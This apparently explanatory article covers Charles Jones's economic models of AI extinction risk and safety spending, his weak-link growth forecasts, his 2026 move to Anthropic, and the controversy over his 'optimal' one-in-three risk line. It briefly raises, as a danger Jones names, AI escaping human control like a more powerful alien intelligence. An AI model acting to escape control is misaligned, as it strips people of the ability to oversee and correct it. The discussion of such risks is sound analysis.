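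It is low even though the public supports asteroid defense. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of adults wanted it to be NASA's top priority, and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it. Chevalier suggests that people may really see extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. Probabilities would be even harder to judge for AI, where even the experts' estimates are subjective. When Chevalier wrote, Congress and the president had kept planetary defense in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

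Countries can also free-ride. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defense, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. Jones's argument still applies to a large country, because he counts only the lives of the people who pay. But Chevalier warns that AI differs from asteroids, because if one country restrains its AI companies, others may push ahead to capture the profits and raise the risk again, making the first country's spending less effective.

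### Risk estimates and the pace of AI

In the slides, Lashkari questions the probabilities because people who answer surveys about rare disasters are prone to overconfidence and sensitive to how a question is framed. Lashkari also quotes two critics of the Grace survey. Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls it part of a "well-funded panic campaign", and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich would prefer a careful analysis of specific risks. Jones's baseline of 1 percent is well below the survey medians. That does not fully answer the objection, because once the cost is corrected, whether any spending is justified in the baseline model depends on whether the risk is 1 or 5 percent.

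Lashkari also asks what people should do if they can't assign a probability at all. One approach, ambiguity aversion, is to choose the action with the best outcome under the worst plausible probabilities. If only the size of the danger is unclear, this favors spending more. But if it's also unclear whether mitigation works, the worst case is one in which the money achieves nothing, and the rule favors spending less. Jones's model also doesn't allow for learning. People in the model choose once, whereas a government could start with a small program and expand it if the research succeeds.

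Of Lashkari's questions, the hardest to answer within the model is whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. In Jones's model, people pay for mitigation while AI progress continues as before. Lashkari observes that most of the measures in a prominent 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would affect development itself. Separation is also hard to imagine given the amounts involved. Lashkari put AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP in 2025, and a Goldman Sachs forecast quoted in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) puts it at 1.8 percent in 2026. Even Jones's minimum of 1 percent for safety would be more than half of the 2026 figure, and it would compete for many of the same researchers and chips.

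Jones does not really defend the separation. In San Francisco he raised the question of what $100 billion would buy, admitted, "Clearly, I don't know", and suggested that the companies could devote more of their computing power to safety. His preferred policy, a tax on the chips that train AI models, would slow AI down on purpose. He proposes a tax of perhaps ten times the chips' price instead of 10 percent, with the revenue going to safety research. He accepts that this would delay cures for diseases. The 2025 model leaves out that delay, but it is central in the earlier models, because with γ of 2 or more, longer lives are the main reason to take a large risk.

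Jones argues for intervention because AI companies face what he calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects the others to race whatever it does and believes it is more careful than they are, so it races too, even though all of them might prefer to slow down together. Jones answers the objection that China would not slow down by saying that two countries can negotiate, as they did over nuclear weapons, and that outside inspectors could verify a tax on chips. The economist Joshua Gans wrote *i think we will be ok* after a conference where Jones's paper was at the center of the debate. Gans agrees that a drastic slowdown is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, but he thinks it won't happen because AI is worth too much.

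### Press coverage and actual spending

The New York Times covered the paper in November 2025, in an article that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Future-proofing*. The article led with the claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or about $300 billion a year, could be justified, and noted that Jones does not say how to spend it. In an interview article by Gilson (2026), published by Stanford's business school in January, Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." He also said a 1 percent risk would be enough to justify action on a large economic scale. Both articles repeated the 8 percent average from the simulations, and neither examined how the model counts costs.

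Estimates of current spending are rough. The Times cited Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who used grant databases to estimate a little over $100 million worldwide in 2024. Jones guessed in San Francisco that the total, including work inside AI companies, was perhaps $1 billion a year, and concluded that the world was probably underinvesting by a factor of 100. His guess is about 0.003 percent of US GDP, far below even the 0.18 percent that his opening estimate implies once the cost covers all ten years.

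## Slower growth forecasts, a move to Anthropic and a public dispute in 2026

*The A.I. Dilemma* assumes, generously, that growth jumps to 10 percent a year as soon as society switches the AI on. In his 2026 work, Jones examines how fast growth would rise and usually finds that it would rise much more slowly. The technical version is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a working paper with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. The version for general readers is "A.I. and Our Economic Future", which the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published in its summer issue.

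Jones's forecasts of slower growth still allow for very capable AI. In the article, which the website Huxiu carried in a Chinese translation, he writes that in ten years AI may be able to do almost everything that skilled people now do on a computer. He describes one future in which AI greatly speeds up growth and another in which it is "business as usual", and expects the truth to lie somewhere between them. Even in the second future, AI matters because it keeps growth from falling below its usual 2 percent as older technologies run out of improvements.

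### How weak links hold growth back

The 2019 chapter with Aghion already contained the idea that slow-improving tasks limit the whole economy. The new article illustrates it with two tasks, one easy to automate and one hard. How well one task can replace another depends on the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Jones sets it to one half, and if each task starts with half of all spending, output is:

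Y = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/H)

E and H are the amounts done of the easy and the hard task. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If machines raise E to 10, output rises to 1.82. Raising E to 100 brings output only to 1.98, and an infinite E brings it to 2. With E infinite, output grows only as fast as H, because people still do the hard task and improve at it slowly.

If the easy tasks start with a share s of spending, making them unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1−s). Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinite software would make the country only about 2 percent richer, as Jones told Stanford alumni in May 2026.

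The result is sensitive to the elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor, highlights a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19 percent. In the two-task example, where the elasticity is 0.5, making half the economy's tasks unlimited doubles output. The general formula gives a gain of 19 percent if the elasticity is 0.2. Spread over 20 years, the smaller one-time gain adds less than 1 percentage point a year to growth, while a doubling adds about 3.5.

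Growth speeds up permanently only when machines take over the hard task as well. If they then improve at both tasks by 10 percent a year, output also grows by 10 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti build their model around this handover. A firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity in that task then rises at the rate machines improve.

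In Jones and Tonetti's data for the United States, machines' productivity at given tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They calculate that about 87 percent of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. These estimates are rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks firms automated in which years, a step they call "heroic".

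### From 2.5 percent to a singularity

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth accelerates in every case because automation helps researchers find ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even this singularity takes more than 30 years to arrive, because machines must first take over the last weak links. In the journal article, Jones writes that growth could pass 5 percent a year once machines do nearly everything, and that some models give more than 10 percent.

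The two simulations differ too much to show how fast growth will be. The answer depends on whether AI resembles earlier machines, each of which took over a narrow range of tasks, or can take over most tasks at about the same time. Bayesian Investor takes the second view in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. He or she expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fast simulation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' belief in weak links. A survey of forecasters by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, supports this explanation. It found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable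 AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

Delays outside the laboratory support Jones's side. Self-driving cars did well in a US government race in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. However, the simulation of slow change uses data from a period when no machine could do general intellectual work, so it is weak evidence against faster change. Jones calls his own perspective "inherently speculative" and expects it to prove wrong in many respects, in a passage quoted in *AI links, 8/21/2026* (Kling, 2026).

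Other economists' estimates for the near future are mostly low. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Aghion and Bunel, who estimate 0.7 points in a reply to him. Forecasts inside AI companies are often much higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, an essay summarized by OODA Loop, calls such rates extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. If that is right, the 10 percent growth that Jones assumed in *The A.I. Dilemma* is too high for at least the next decade.

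### What slower growth does to the gamble

Halving the growth rate reverses the recommendation of the simple 2023 model. At an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, 10 percent growth gives a ratio of growth to risk of 10, well above the 6 that a year of life is worth today. With log utility, society would then use the AI for 40 years, at a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With 5 percent growth the ratio is only 5, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

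The richer model, in which society faces a one-time extinction risk on adopting AI, reacts less sharply. Putting slower growth into Jones's formula gives these risk cutoffs:

| Growth with AI | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% from the start | 36% | 4.9% |
| 5% from the start | 18% | 3.2% |
| 4% from the start | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% for 25 years, then 10% | 26% | 1.9% |

The last row is closest to the idea of weak links, in which the large gains arrive late. When γ is 2, a 25-year delay weakens the case for AI more than a permanent fall in growth from 10 to 4 percent does, because people are already much richer by the time the boom begins and gain little from it.

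Slower growth matters far less if AI also makes people live longer. With γ = 2 and mortality halved immediately, cutting growth from 10 to 5 percent lowers the cutoff only from 29 to 28 percent. But medicine has weak links too. AI may design a drug in a day, but patients still have to take it for months or years before anyone knows whether it works. If the halved mortality and the 10 percent growth both arrive 25 years late, the cutoff falls to about 19 percent. *Conversable Economist* suggests that health gains may matter more for wellbeing than growth, and in Jones's models they clearly would.

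Jones argues that weak links, which delay AI's benefits, may bring its dangers forward. Damage to a single essential task can hurt the whole economy. In the two-task formula, an unlimited supply of something that makes up 2 percent of GDP adds 2 percent to output, but losing nine tenths of it cuts output by 15 percent. An AI better than any person at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had automated enough of the economy to make everyone rich. The article also mentions autonomous weapons. In the May talk, Jones added the danger of losing control of AI, which he compared to the arrival of an alien intelligence more powerful than people.

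These dangers are broader than the extinction risk in his earlier models. A collapse of the banking system would be terrible but wouldn't kill everyone, so the 15 percent loss of output can't go into the earlier formulas as an extinction risk. But if serious risks come first and the benefits decades later, the cutoffs in the last row of the table are a better guide than the ones Jones published.

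### The move to Anthropic

On June 30, 2026, Jones went on leave from Stanford and the National Bureau of Economic Research to become an employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to a note about the author in the Chinese translation, Anthropic contacted him about a job when the article was already in proofs. He joined the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank. Anthropic says that the institute will report candidly on what the company learns about its technology, and that the institute's findings will help decide how the company acts.

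In July, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh named Jones to one of five new task forces reviewing the central bank's work. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that Jones, the investor Marc Andreessen and Asha Sharma of Microsoft lead the group on productivity and jobs. Anthropic says Jones serves on the task force as an independent expert.

In September, Anthropic published research that Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. It is unclear whether Jones worked on it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* objected that the company's economic model had no outcome in which everybody dies, although Anthropic employees had just publicly put the chance of that within a decade above 10 percent. Jones's papers show that economists can include such an outcome,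 but only by making assumptions that nobody can check.

### The dispute over a 1-in-3 risk

In late June, after news of the appointment, Miotti (2026), the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, introduced Jones on social media as an economist about to join Anthropic. Miotti then quoted a line from Jones's earlier paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, which calls a one-third risk of human extinction "optimal" under log utility if survival would make living standards 55 times as high.

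The quotation included the condition about log utility, but headlines soon omitted it. Kovalenko (2026) wrote in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, under the headline *"Acceptable" 33 Percent Probability of Human Extinction*, that a leading AI company had hired an expert. The Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru reported that an Anthropic economist had called the risk of humanity's disappearance "optimal" for the sake of superintelligent AI. The site credited a Financial Times article with drawing attention to the research.

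Jones does not find a one-third chance of extinction acceptable. He used the word "optimal" for the best choice under one set of assumptions. With γ = 2, the same calculation gives a 4 percent chance, and Jones argues against setting γ at 1 or less. In 2025 he argued for large spending on reducing the danger.

Pointing to log utility does not fully answer the critics. The same paper gives a cutoff of 29 percent with γ = 2 if AI halves mortality, and Jones takes that case seriously. Someone who rejects such gambles altogether disagrees with his method, which counts extinction as no worse than the separate deaths of everyone alive. The model also describes a society choosing for itself, whereas an AI company would keep much of the profit and impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. Jones made a similar point in his May talk, saying that AI companies do not take into account the risks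 they create for everyone else.

### Can an economist work for an AI company?

The concern about independence would remain even if nobody had misread the paper. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that since May, Anthropic had hired Jones and Anton Korinek, and Google had hired Alexander Imas. All three are on leave from their universities. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization studying AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust, so it would be a loss if the three could not speak freely.

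Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so his account is not evidence against Anthropic in particular. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks researchers who hope for a job at an AI company may avoid certain topics or recommendations even before they are hired. The date on which Anthropic contacted Jones cannot rule this out in his case, but his record counts against it, because before joining he proposed a heavy tax on AI chips, which would be very expensive for any company that trains large models.

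The case for joining Anthropic is that AI companies have data and computing power that universities lack. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, says its research gives the world better data even when the findings are unfavorable to AI. The most useful information for Jones would be how fast AI is taking over research tasks and how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, two numbers he badly needs for his models. Both are easier to study from inside a company that does AI research and safety work.

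Access still has limits. Pamela Mishkin, who once led economic research at OpenAI and left the company in May, told Tiku that records of how people use a chatbot do not show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job. Watching an employer redesign its whole workflow would show this, but that happens at the AI companies' customers.
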